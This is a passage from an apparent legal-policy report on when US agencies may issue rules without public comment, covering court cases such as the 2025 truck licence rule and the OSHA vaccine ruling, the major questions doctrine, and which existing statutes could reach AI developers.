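A court is unlikely to believe that an agency had no time for comments if the agency had already delayed acting. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit rejected an emergency rule that the Federal Aviation Administration had taken two years to issue. The D.C. and Sixth Circuits both thought the Attorney General's seven-month wait to issue the sex-offender rule undercut the claim of urgency. Congress had also given the states more than three years to comply with the registration law, which made it harder to argue that the rule couldn't wait a few months for comments.

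A federal court in California rejected the claim of good cause for the October 2020 rule on H-1B visas, which was issued more than eight months into the pandemic emergency. The court cited earlier cases in which delays of six to eight months had defeated such claims. The Supreme Court, however, accepted the two months that officials spent preparing the vaccination rule. An agency can therefore take two months and still show good cause, but a six-month delay puts its claim at risk. An agency that ignored a problem for two months would presumably do worse than one that spent the time gathering evidence.

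Courts are more forgiving of a rushed rule when someone other than the agency caused the rush. Airlines used to divide scarce landing slots at one airport by voluntary agreement. The first time they failed to agree, just before a holiday season, the Federal Aviation Administration allocated the slots by a temporary rule, and an appeals court upheld it in 1981. The agency had no reason to write the rule earlier, because the voluntary system had always worked.

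Courts don't accept a tight deadline set by Congress as good cause on its own. They also reject a shortage of staff, a wish to clear up legal uncertainty, and the fact that a rule is only temporary. An agency therefore can't defend an interim final rule simply by pointing out that it is interim.

However, several weak reasons can together amount to good cause. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the Department of Agriculture had 60 days and three full-time employees to write interim rules for a child nutrition programme, under a complicated new law that also required several other rules. The D.C. Circuit held that the deadline and the understaffing together were good cause, though neither would have been enough alone.

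### Ordinary business hardship

Agencies sometimes skip public comment to spare a company a cost, but courts usually don't accept this as good cause. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the EPA had issued an interim final rule that let makers of heavy diesel engines keep selling engines that failed an emissions standard if they paid a penalty. It was trying to help one manufacturer that would soon have been unable to sell its engines legally. Competitors that had met the standard sued and won.

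The D.C. Circuit reasoned that new regulations nearly always make life harder for some manufacturer. If that hardship were good cause, agencies could skip notice and comment almost every time a company struggled to comply. The EPA also couldn't call the comment period "unnecessary", since the manufacturer's competitors clearly had comments to make. Another appeals court later held that "mere pocketbook" harm to regulated companies is generally not good cause.

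Large and sudden economic disruption can be good cause. In the early 1980s the D.C. Circuit accepted good cause where delay threatened the finances of the health insurance programme for federal employees, and where it threatened poultry producers with serious losses and consumers with shortages or higher prices. In both cases an unexpected court decision had forced the agency to act quickly. It's hard to say how much weight to give the size of the harm and how much to give the surprise. But an agency that wanted to loosen an AI rule because one developer found it expensive would look much more like the EPA in *Mack Trucks*.

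### When the warning itself does harm

When the government proposes a rule, some people will act before it takes effect. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, a special federal appeals court repeatedly upheld price controls that the government had imposed without warning. If officials had announced that the permitted price of crude oil would rise the following month, producers would have had a reason to hold oil back and make the shortage worse. If officials had announced a price freeze, sellers would have rushed to raise prices before it began. The court accepted the government's predictions without much proof, as long as they were reasonable.

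Judges have become harder to persuade since then. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission wanted to impose stricter permit requirements for gas projects without notice, arguing that notice would lead developers to rush to build environmentally damaging projects before the requirements applied. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because companies plan construction long in advance, whereas they can change prices overnight. The commission had no evidence that developers could speed up and asked the court to rely on the agency's expertise alone.

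In decisions from 2018 and 2021 on two rules restricting asylum, the Ninth Circuit was similarly unconvinced by the government's argument that advance notice would cause a surge of people across the southern border during the comment period. The court found this too speculative. It also worried that accepting the argument would mean agencies rarely had to take comments on a restriction, since announcing almost any restriction gives people some reason to act before it takes effect.

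The cases are fairly consistent if the test is how fast people can respond to advance notice of a rule, how much damage they can do before it takes effect, and whether the agency can prove either. Releasing a model seems closer to changing a price than to building a pipeline, because a developer can do it in an afternoon. But a regulator would still need evidence that developers were likely to do so before the rule took effect, and after *Tennessee Gas* it couldn't rely only on its claim to know the industry.

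### The truck licence rule of 2025

A recent case raised several of these issues. On 29 September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, issued an interim final rule on commercial driving licences for people who live in the United States but whose legal home is abroad. Until then, an American work permit was enough to qualify. The rule limited these licences to people with visas for seasonal farm workers, other temporary workers or certain investors. Public Citizen, which represents some of the challengers, says that about 200,000 working drivers stand to lose their licences.

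The agency gave two reasons for acting without public comment. It said states couldn't check these drivers' records abroad, so some of the drivers might be dangerous, and it cited five fatal crashes from that year. It also predicted that advance notice would cause a rush of applications from people who were about to become ineligible.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), two of the three judges suspended the rule on 13 November, 45 days after it was published. They found that the challengers were likely to win on good cause, mainly because of the agency's own figures. The FMCSA had conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence of a link between where drivers come from and how safely they drive. Drivers with these licences held about 5 percent of all commercial licences, but the five crashes were about 0.2 percent of the year's fatal crashes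 involving large trucks and buses. The agency also expected less experienced drivers to replace them, so the judges saw no net gain in safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and some of her objections are strong. The agency had cited "at least" five fatal crashes as examples, but the majority treated five as the total, so the 0.2 percent figure may well be too low. Henderson also thought the agency had the kind of evidence of a rush that was missing in *Tennessee Gas*. After the FMCSA announced in June 2021 that new training requirements would apply from the following February, the number of licences issued climbed, and it nearly doubled in the last month before the deadline.

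The majority didn't respond to the point about a rush, perhaps because it didn't think it needed to. A rush of applications is harmful only if the applicants are more dangerous than other drivers, which the agency had admitted it couldn't show. But the order would have been more useful to other agencies if the judges had said so, because it leaves unclear whether one well-documented past surge is enough to support a prediction of another.

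The rule had other problems that good cause couldn't have fixed. The relevant statute required the agency to consult the states first, but the FMCSA had skipped this step, saying that consultation wasn't practicable and that the costs to states would be small. The majority pointed out that the statute has no exception for either reason. When the agency's lawyers offered a better argument in court, the judges refused to consider it, because a court can uphold a rule only for the reasons the agency gave when issuing it. An agency that writes its explanation in a week therefore can't defend the rule later with reasons it left out. The majority also thought the rule was probably arbitrary, partly because the agency had played down the cost to drivers of losing their jobs.

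The judges decided only that the challengers were likely to succeed, and the court may never settle whether the agency had good cause. The FMCSA kept taking comments and on 13 February 2026 issued a final rule that retained the interim rule with minor changes (FMCSA, *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)*, 2026). A week later, the court paused the case about the interim rule until it decides the challenge to the final rule, as the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) notes in a brief supporting the challengers.

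The final rule took effect on 16 March, and on 5 May a panel voted 2–1 not to suspend it, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Robert Wilkins, the only judge on both panels, would have suspended the final rule too. The court scheduled argument for 15 September 2026.

The emergency route gained the FMCSA very little. Its interim rule applied for about six weeks before the court first paused it on 10 November. The final rule, which followed public comment, came out 137 days after the interim one. If the agency had published an ordinary proposal in September and worked at the same speed, it could have had a binding rule at about the same time without a dispute over good cause.

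### How often agencies win

Courts review very few claims of good cause. Schneider reports the best figures, from the law professor Babette Boliek, who found that agencies claimed good cause for 4,986 rules from 1995 to 2011. Courts reviewed 74 of those rules, or about 1.5 percent, and rejected the claim in 18. That is roughly a quarter of the rules they reviewed, and fewer than 1 in 250 overall.

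Neither number is a good estimate of how often agencies break the law. People sue when a rule costs them enough to justify hiring lawyers and they think they can win. Many of the 4,912 unreviewed rules were harmless corrections that nobody wanted to challenge, but some were probably unlawful and hurt people who couldn't afford to sue. The cases that reach court involve a mixture of weak good-cause claims and high stakes, and an agency that expects to lose can sometimes replace the rule before the judge rules. The figures also stop three years before *Sorenson*.

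Raso (2019), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies skip required procedures more often when a lawsuit is less likely, so they seem to know which rules are unlikely to be challenged. Where the threat of a lawsuit was low, agencies avoided the procedures for more than 90 percent of rules. Raso also found that courts enforce the procedures inconsistently when someone does sue.

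For a rule that restricted a leading AI company, the 1.5 percent figure would be almost meaningless. The company would have the money and the motive to sue, so the agency should assume that a court will read its reasons. It is unclear whether the agency's chances would then be as good as three in four, because many of the rules in Boliek's count had much less at stake, and a company with good lawyers would look for the same weaknesses that defeated the truck licence rule.

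### Should courts be stricter, or allow more speed?

Schneider argues, partly from the APA's text, that every court should review good cause *de novo*. The APA requires courts to set aside rules made "without observance of procedure required by law", which includes rules issued without comment when the agency lacked good cause. If the more deferential standard already covered procedural mistakes, Congress would have had no reason to write a separate provision for them.

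The practical argument for strict review is that an agency saves a lot of time by claiming good cause and faces consequences only if it loses in court. Neither Congress nor the White House is likely to stop it, since both care more about what a rule does than about how the agency made it. But in a survey of more than 100 officials who draft rules, 87 percent agreed that drafters think about later court review. A few strict decisions could therefore change how agencies behave in thousands of cases that never reach a court.

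Seidenfeld thinks courts should instead be more lenient, at least with interim final rules. Notice and comment was a fairly light procedure when Congress wrote the good cause exception. It has since become so burdensome that Seidenfeld once counted up to 109 steps an agency might have to complete before issuing a final rule. The public goes without a rule's benefits while it is delayed, and judges who accept only emergencies ignore that loss. An interim final rule takes effect immediately and still lets the public comment before the final version. Seidenfeld therefore argues that courts should accept one unless it is likely to leave the public worse off overall. Lin's comparison with a court's preliminary injunction leads to much the same conclusion.

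Seidenfeld would require an agency to have objective evidence that its interim rule is better than the existing situation. A difference in values wouldn't count, so a new administration couldn't use interim rules just to impose its preferences. Seidenfeld also takes seriously the danger that comments have less influence once a rule is in force. By then, companies have paid to comply with it and officials have defended it in public, so both have reasons to leave it alone. Seidenfeld therefore considers whether judges should review the final rule differently when an interim one came first.

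The law professors Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson think these dangers are serious enough that courts should presume a rule is invalid if the agency took comments only after issuing it, unless the agency proves otherwise. Squillace takes a middle position, recommending that agencies invite comments when they use the exception but avoid using it for major rules. That advice would exclude many of the most urgent AI rules from the fast route, since a serious restriction on a widely used model could easily cost $100 million a year.

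Seidenfeld seems right that delay does real harm, which the traditional test mostly ignores. But the bargain works only if agencies later answer objections and issue a final rule, and GAO's 2026 study found no final version for 64 of 116 major interim rules. Until that changes, judges have good reason to ask for strong evidence at the start, because agencies may never have to answer the objections later. So far, judges still ask for it. The truck licence rule invited comments until 28 November 2025, and Henderson counted this in the agency's favour, but the majority gave it no weight.

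Congress could set a deadline for agencies to follow an interim rule with an ordinary rulemaking. Under a version of the Regulatory Accountability Act introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress, an interim rule issued because delay would be "impracticable" or "contrary to the public interest" would expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun an ordinary rulemaking to replace it.

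## Whether any agency has the power to make the rule

An agency can face a real emergency, lawfully skip public comment, and still lose in court because Congress never gave it power over the problem. The clearest example is a pair of COVID-19 vaccination rules that two federal agencies published on 5 November 2021. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (*NFIB v. OSHA*), and allowed the rule for health workers, in *Biden v. Missouri*.

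### Two vaccine rules for one emergency

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote the rule for employers, and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the two largest public health insurance programmes, wrote the one for health workers. President Biden had announced both rules in September, so each agency had about two months to prepare.

| | Workplace rule | Health-worker rule |
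|---|---|---|
| Statute | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | Medicare and Medicaid statutes |
| Reason for skipping comment | The 1970 act's own emergency procedure | Good cause under the APA |
| Who had to comply | Employers with 100 or more staff, about 84 million workers in all | Facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money, over 10 million workers |
| What it required | Vaccination, or weekly tests and a mask | Vaccination, with medical and religious exemptions |
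| Supreme Court vote | Blocked, 6–3 | Allowed, 5–4 |

OSHA had the stronger claim to skip public comment because the 1970 act lets it issue an "emergency temporary standard" that binds employers on the day of publication, without relying on the APA's good cause exception. To do so, OSHA must show that workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA also labelled its *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021) an interim final rule and invited comments.

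The Court blocked the rule anyway. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the majority held in an unsigned opinion that Congress had empowered OSHA "to set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures". People also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events, so the majority didn't regard it as an occupational hazard in most jobs. OSHA had never issued a comparable rule in its half century. The majority thought a measure this intrusive, affecting this many people, needed clear authorisation from Congress.

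The three dissenters replied that the act doesn't say a danger must exist only at work. They considered the virus both a "new hazard" and a physically harmful agent, and they seem to have the better argument on the statute's wording. That makes the case more worrying for a regulator, because OSHA lost even though its rule arguably fitted the text.

The size of the emergency didn't help OSHA's case either. OSHA estimated that its rule would save over 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalisations in six months. The challengers predicted billions of dollars in costs and hundreds of thousands of resignations. The majority declined to weigh these effects against each other, saying that was a job for elected officials.

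The health-worker rule rested on a different power. Congress had authorised the health secretary to set conditions for facilities that receive Medicare money, including those the secretary finds necessary for patients' health and safety. The secretary found that at least 35 percent of staff at some facilities were unvaccinated, that these workers could infect vulnerable patients, and that fear of infection was keeping some people from seeking care. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the Court held that the rule "fits neatly within the language of the statute". The secretary had long set conditions on infection control and health workers' qualifications. The vaccination requirement went further than any of these, but the Court noted that the secretary had never faced an infection problem on this scale.

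Good cause mattered only after that. The majority accepted the claim of good cause despite the two months of preparation, because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was coming. The statute also required the secretary to consult the states, but the majority allowed the consultation to happen afterwards, during the late comment period. In the truck licence case almost four years later, the D.C. Circuit was less forgiving of an agency that hadn't consulted the states first.

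Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three other justices, would have blocked the health-worker rule on procedural grounds alone. He noted that vaccines had been widely available for ten months, and objected that the majority had set no limit on when an agency can "regulate first and listen later". If one more justice had joined him, *Biden v. Missouri* would have become a leading case against interim final rules.

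Seven of the nine justices voted either for the government on both rules or against it on both. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh distinguished between them, so the two decisions don't provide a precise test. Still, the health secretary was adding a condition to a programme that already had many, while OSHA was using a workplace statute against a danger that existed everywhere.

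According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022), the Court said OSHA could still plainly issue "targeted regulations" where a job carries a special risk, such as for researchers who handle the virus or people who work in particularly crowded or cramped places. By the same reasoning, OSHA could probably regulate robots that injure warehouse workers. It would have much more trouble justifying regulation of a chatbot merely because people use it at work as well as at home.

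### OSHA's record with emergency standards

Courts had blocked OSHA's emergency standards before the vaccine rule. *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA): COVID-19 Emergency Temporary Standards* (Szymendera, 2022) lists all 11 that OSHA has issued since 1971. Nobody challenged three of them. Courts completely blocked five, which covered pesticides (1973), commercial diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983) and vaccination (2021). They struck down part of a sixth, on 14 cancer-causing chemicals, and refused to suspend a seventh, on a chemical used to make plastics. Unions and others sued over the remaining one, which protected health workers from COVID-19, but OSHA withdrew most of it before a court ruled.

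Only one of the seven standards that courts ruled on survived intact. Szymendera's text counts four fully blocked standards, apparently leaving out the vaccine rule, which the accompanying table lists as stayed. Bloomberg Government's *What Past Battles Mean for OSHA’s Covid Vaccine Plan*, written before that rule came out, gives a matching count of six challenges and one survivor. The sample is tiny and most of the cases are from the 1970s, but the record is poor for a power that Congress created for emergencies.

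An agency can lose in court even when everyone knows the product is deadly, as OSHA did with asbestos. OSHA claimed that without its six-month emergency standard, 80 workers would eventually die from the asbestos they breathed during those months. A federal appeals court found too little support for that number. It also thought the standard was unnecessary, partly because existing rules required respirators. OSHA argued that those rules were hard to enforce, but the court didn't consider that a good enough reason to use "the most dramatic weapon" the agency had. OSHA then issued no emergency standards for 38 years.

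In 2006 two unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that researchers had linked to a serious lung disease in workers. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to prove grave danger but would have struggled to prove that the standard was necessary, because food companies were already removing the chemical. An AI company that quickly withdraws a harmful feature, as X did with Grok's photo editing, could weaken a regulator's case for an emergency rule in the same way.

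The 1970 act also requires OSHA to follow an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months, which the agency usually can't do. GAO looked at 59 significant OSHA standards issued from 1981 to 2010 and found that they took an average of seven years and nine months, including more than three years after the proposal. OSHA withdrew most of its emergency standard for health workers in December 2021 because the six months had run out.

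### The major questions doctrine

Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *NFIB v. OSHA* identified the major questions doctrine as the principle behind the demand for clear authorisation. An agency can normally rely on the best reading of a statute, but under this doctrine it needs unusually clear words from Congress to make a rule of vast economic or political significance. Courts that apply the doctrine doubt that Congress would hand over such a decision without saying so plainly, especially if the agency has found an "unheralded" power in an old statute.

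The Court formally adopted the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about the EPA's authority over power plants. In 2023 it used the doctrine to stop the Biden administration from cancelling student loans under a law that allowed officials to "waive or modify" loan requirements. A rule requiring government approval for new AI models seems an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because it would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world and the agency would have to base it on a statute that doesn't mention AI.

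The latest important case is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. Trump was the first president to use it for tariffs, which he imposed from February 2025 on goods from nearly every country. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act doesn't authorise them, because the power to regulate does not ordinarily include the power to tax. None of the eight other verbs Congress listed alongside "regulate", such as "investigate" and "prohibit", allows the President to raise revenue either.

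The majority split over the doctrine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result using "the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation". Kavanaugh, Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas dissented and argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs statutes anyway.

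The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the major questions doctrine now looks weaker. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have upheld the tariffs without it. Barrett now describes it as simply a way to find a statute's most natural reading, which differs greatly from Gorsuch's view that it protects Congress's lawmaking power by requiring a clear statement.

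Levin is probably right that the doctrine will decide fewer cases, but that helps an AI regulator only a little. Three justices who dislike the doctrine still read the statute narrowly enough to strike down the President's most important economic policy. And since *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

A declared emergency doesn't seem to make much difference either. Roberts wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion, so it doesn't bind lower courts. But the exception the dissenters proposed was for foreign affairs, so it would be of little use to an agency regulating how American companies treat American users.

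The split could matter more for export controls. Three justices would exempt foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine, and three others see little need for it. If all six held to those views, only the other three would apply it to a restriction on sending AI models abroad. The government would still have to show that the restriction fits the ordinary meaning of the statute, which it failed to do with tariffs.

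### Which powers reach an AI developer

No federal agency has general responsibility for the safety of AI models. Congress has given several agencies powers for other purposes that also cover some developers or some uses of their models.

| Power | Whom it reaches | What the agency can compel | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control (Commerce Department) | Anyone who sends controlled software or technology abroad, or releases it to foreign nationals in the United States | A licence before the transfer | Safety duties towards Americans |
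| Consumer protection (Federal Trade Commission) | Most companies | An end to unfair or deceptive practices, usually one company at a time | Dangers with no clear injury to consumers |
| Communications (Federal Communications Commission) | Phone companies, broadcasters and people who make automated calls | Limits on calls that use AI-generated voices, for example | Most websites and apps, and the models behind them |
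| Vehicle safety (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration) | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | Safety standards and recalls, including for driving software | Models with no role in a vehicle |
| Medical-device safety (Food and Drug Administration) | Makers of products intended for medical use, including some software | Review before sale, recalls and bans | General chatbots with no stated medical purpose |
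| Critical infrastructure (several agencies) | Operators of pipelines, airlines, power grids and similar systems | Security measures and incident reports | The developer of a model that attackers use |

Export control is the most powerful of these for a regulator that needs to act quickly. Congress exempted it from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements, so the Commerce Department doesn't have to prove good cause. In January 2025 the department announced an interim final rule that would require companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The department dropped the rule that May under the new administration, two days before most companies had to comply. In June 2026 it used its export powers to stop foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models.

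But the department's power depends on a foreign connection. Although it can decide who may receive a model, it can't use the same power to require that the model refuse to digitally undress Americans in photographs, or that its developer test it for dangerous behaviour before offering it to domestic customers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also reaches developers directly, and its statute is broad. A practice is "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Misrepresenting safety testing could also count as deception. But the FTC is slow to write general rules defining unfair practices, because Congress makes it follow a more demanding procedure than the APA's, with a chance for an informal hearing. The agency is therefore much better suited to pursuing one company than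 to writing emergency rules for an industry.

The powers over vehicles and medical devices are strong but narrow. The Food and Drug Administration can make a proposed ban on a device take effect immediately if the device poses an unreasonable, direct and substantial danger to health. If an AI system sold to diagnose cancer began missing tumours, the agency would have ample authority to act. It would have a much weaker case against a general chatbot that gave someone bad medical advice, because its authority depends on what the maker intends a product to do.

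Communications law is an even less promising basis for a general AI rule. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission couldn't regulate internet providers the way it regulates phone companies. With so little authority over internet access, the commission would have trouble claiming authority over a chatbot that people use online.

The government can usually protect critical infrastructure more easily than it can restrain an AI model that threatens it. If a new AI system could break into pipeline controls, the Transportation Security Administration could order pipeline companies to strengthen their defences, but it has no similar power to order the developer to withdraw the system. Information technology is also officially a critical sector, but no agency has a general power to impose security rules on it.

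None of these laws gives an agency clear authority to make every leading developer test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft, or delay a release after a failed test. These requirements are roughly what people mean by AI safety regulation. An agency can impose parts of them when a case involves a particular use, a foreign user or a misleading statement.

Agencies could also refuse to buy AI models from developers that don't meet certain safety conditions, an approach similar to the one that worked in *Biden v. Missouri*. The APA exempts rules about contracts from notice and comment. But a developer can decline the money, and there are limits on what the government can use the threat of losing it to achieve. In February 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.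 A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

### What the June 2026 executive order left out

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that comes closer to filling this gap than any of the administration's earlier actions. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to assess the hacking abilities of new models. Developers of the most capable models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

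The arrangement is voluntary. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", which this provision rules out.

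The disclaimer gave up less than it seems to, because an executive order can't create a power that Congress hasn't granted. The order cites no statute as a basis for controlling AI models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately have stopped a mandatory permit system that lacked statutory authority, and that even a Supreme Court friendly to Trump would not have rushed to approve it.

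The disclaimer also left agencies' existing powers in place. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export-control directive to Anthropic, although the order gave the department only a consultative role in designing the tests. A developer that reads the order as a promise of voluntary regulation could therefore face binding requirements it did not expect.

### How far old statutes can stretch

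The first argument for using existing law is that Congress often writes statutes broadly because it can't predict new products. It didn't list every unfair practice for the FTC or every vaccine for the health secretary. *Biden v. Missouri* shows that broad statutory language can support an unprecedented measure if the agency has long taken similar ones. *NFIB v. OSHA* left open the possibility of targeted rules, and the major questions doctrine seems less of an obstacle after the tariff case.

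In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so courts never had to decide whether the act authorized that requirement.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept that existing emergency powers might allow the government to restrict a dangerous AI system in a true emergency. But they think the government would need new legislation to require developers to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it, because of the major questions doctrine and other principles of administrative law. The Brennan Center likewise describes Congress as the only branch that can establish and fund an independent authority to test, and perhaps license, advanced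 models.

This reply seems right, and it would hold even if the doctrine weakened. A vehicle regulator that claimed authority over all AI models because some of them drive cars would lose on an ordinary reading of its statute. Emergency powers are also narrower than they sound. The 1977 act that Trump used for tariffs requires a threat wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Foreign spies stealing an American model would probably qualify, but a domestic accident caused by an American company's model probably wouldn't.

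An agency can defend a reporting duty more easily than a licensing requirement, because reporting costs less and leaves the developer free to release the model. Rules about one harmful feature are also easier to defend than rules about AI in general. But a hurried agency tends to write broadly, and in *NFIB v. OSHA* the rule's breadth made the justices doubt that Congress had authorised it.

Some limits would remain even if Congress acted. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop speech before it happens, and developers could argue that publishing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow a licensing system with proper safeguards. They expect the government to have much more difficulty keeping AI research secret, because it would have to prove a direct, immediate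 and irreparable threat to public safety. Courts have not settled how these principles apply to AI.

An existing statute might have been broad enough to cover the Grok images. In 2015, the FTC used its power over unfair practices against a man who ran a "revenge porn" website, even though the women in the photographs were not customers. It could have made a similar argument about women whose pictures Grok's users altered. But the 2015 order bound only the man who ran the website.

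## What happens to a rule after it is challenged

A rule that an agency issues without advance comment binds people until a court suspends or cancels it, or the agency replaces it. That can take six weeks or more than five years, and even a company that wins its case may have to keep obeying the rule. An agency can also make up for the missing comment period during the lawsuit, and in 2020 the Supreme Court made that much easier.

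### Who can sue, and what a stay does

To challenge a rule, a person or company must show that it harms them in a concrete way that a court could put right. A developer that has to change or withdraw a model could easily show this. Its competitors might qualify too, as competitors did in *Mack Trucks*. A challenger who objects to the lack of a comment period doesn't have to prove that comments would have changed the rule. People charged with breaking a rule can also challenge it in their defence, as the sex offenders did, sometimes years after it took effect.

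A lawsuit doesn't suspend the rule unless the court grants a stay. Courts do this mainly when the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Judges also weigh the public interest, which an agency responding to a dangerous AI system would surely stress.

The truck drivers got their stay within weeks, but the operators of the largest American airports did not get one. In October 2020 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed making airports search their workers at random before they enter secure areas. It asked the airports, but not the public, for comments. It heard from 170 airport operators and several trade groups, nearly all of which raised concerns, and finalised the rule in April 2023 with few substantive changes. The challengers asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, but the rule took effect that September.

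On 22 August 2025, in *City of Billings v. TSA*, the same court ruled that the TSA should have let everyone comment, including the workers it wanted searched. The agency had relied on its own regulation for amending airport security plans rather than claiming good cause. Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) wrote that an agency can't "simply rulemake its way out" of the APA. By then the rule had been in force for almost two years. An agency can therefore lose even after a court refuses to stay its rule.

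### Cancelling a rule or sending it back

When a court finds that an agency wrongly skipped public comment, it normally vacates the rule, which cancels it for everyone. In the airport case, the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule but delayed the effect because the TSA had adopted it in response to serious security concerns. The judges withheld their mandate, the formal order that puts a decision into effect, until the TSA adopts a lawful replacement or decides that it doesn't need one. In the meantime, the airports had to keep searching their workers. The judges set no deadline, but the TSA must report on its progress every 60 days.

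A court can reach much the same result through remand without vacatur, in which it sends a rule back to the agency for correction but leaves it in force. Judges weigh the seriousness of the agency's mistake against the disruption that cancelling the rule would cause. This remedy is the exception, according to the Congressional Research Service, and even courts that use it for other procedural mistakes tend to vacate rules issued with no advance notice or comment. Still, a regulator with good evidence that an AI system is dangerous can use that evidence to defend its claim of good cause and, if that fails, to argue that the rule should stay in force while the agency takes comments.

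Agencies also argue that skipping comment made no difference. The APA requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", so judges disregard mistakes that didn't affect anyone's substantial rights, as they do under the harmless error rule in ordinary civil cases. They rarely accept this argument from an agency that took no comments at all. The D.C. Circuit has held that such a failure can't be harmless "if there is any uncertainty at all" about its effect. Some uncertainty nearly always remains, because people who couldn't comment also couldn't put their evidence on the record, and a judge can't easily tell what they might have changed. An agency might succeed if its rule was the only reasonable one it could have issued.

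The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, excused the Attorney General's failure to take comments on the sex-offender rule, partly because the Attorney General had already answered the defendant's arguments when issuing it. Four other appeals courts refused to call the same error harmless (Hickman and Thomson 2016, *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*).

Courts treat a missing 30-day delay more lightly because people lost only time to prepare. Two appeals courts treated the rule as if it had taken effect 30 days later. Another required the challenger to show harm during those 30 days. An AI company might therefore escape a fine for something it did in the first week, but not for the same act two months later.

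Challengers who win can get very different remedies, even against the same rule. In March 1978, a month after the deadline Congress had set, the EPA published a list of areas that failed its air quality standards. It had changed many of the classifications that states had submitted, and it took comments only after publishing the list. States, cities and businesses sued around the country.

| Appeals court | What it did about the EPA's list |
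|---|---|
| Sixth and Seventh Circuits | Accepted the claim of good cause, so the list stood |
| Third Circuit | Excused the challengers until the EPA had heard them, but kept the list for everyone else |
| Fifth and D.C. Circuits | Struck down the classifications in dispute and told the EPA to take comments |
| Eighth Circuit | Set aside the classifications in dispute, but left them in effect until the EPA had taken comments |
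| Ninth Circuit | Left the classifications in place while the EPA repeated the process |

The Third Circuit thought cancelling the list for everyone would endanger Congress's whole plan for controlling air pollution, so it granted relief only to the parties in the case. The federal government now wants the Supreme Court to consider whether courts may ever extend relief beyond the parties.

### Whom a ruling protects after *Trump v. CASA*

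In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the President's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court sharply limited nationwide injunctions, which are court orders that forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone. Courts can now generally use injunctions to protect only the people who sued. But the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, points out that the Court left open in a footnote whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges vacate agency actions.

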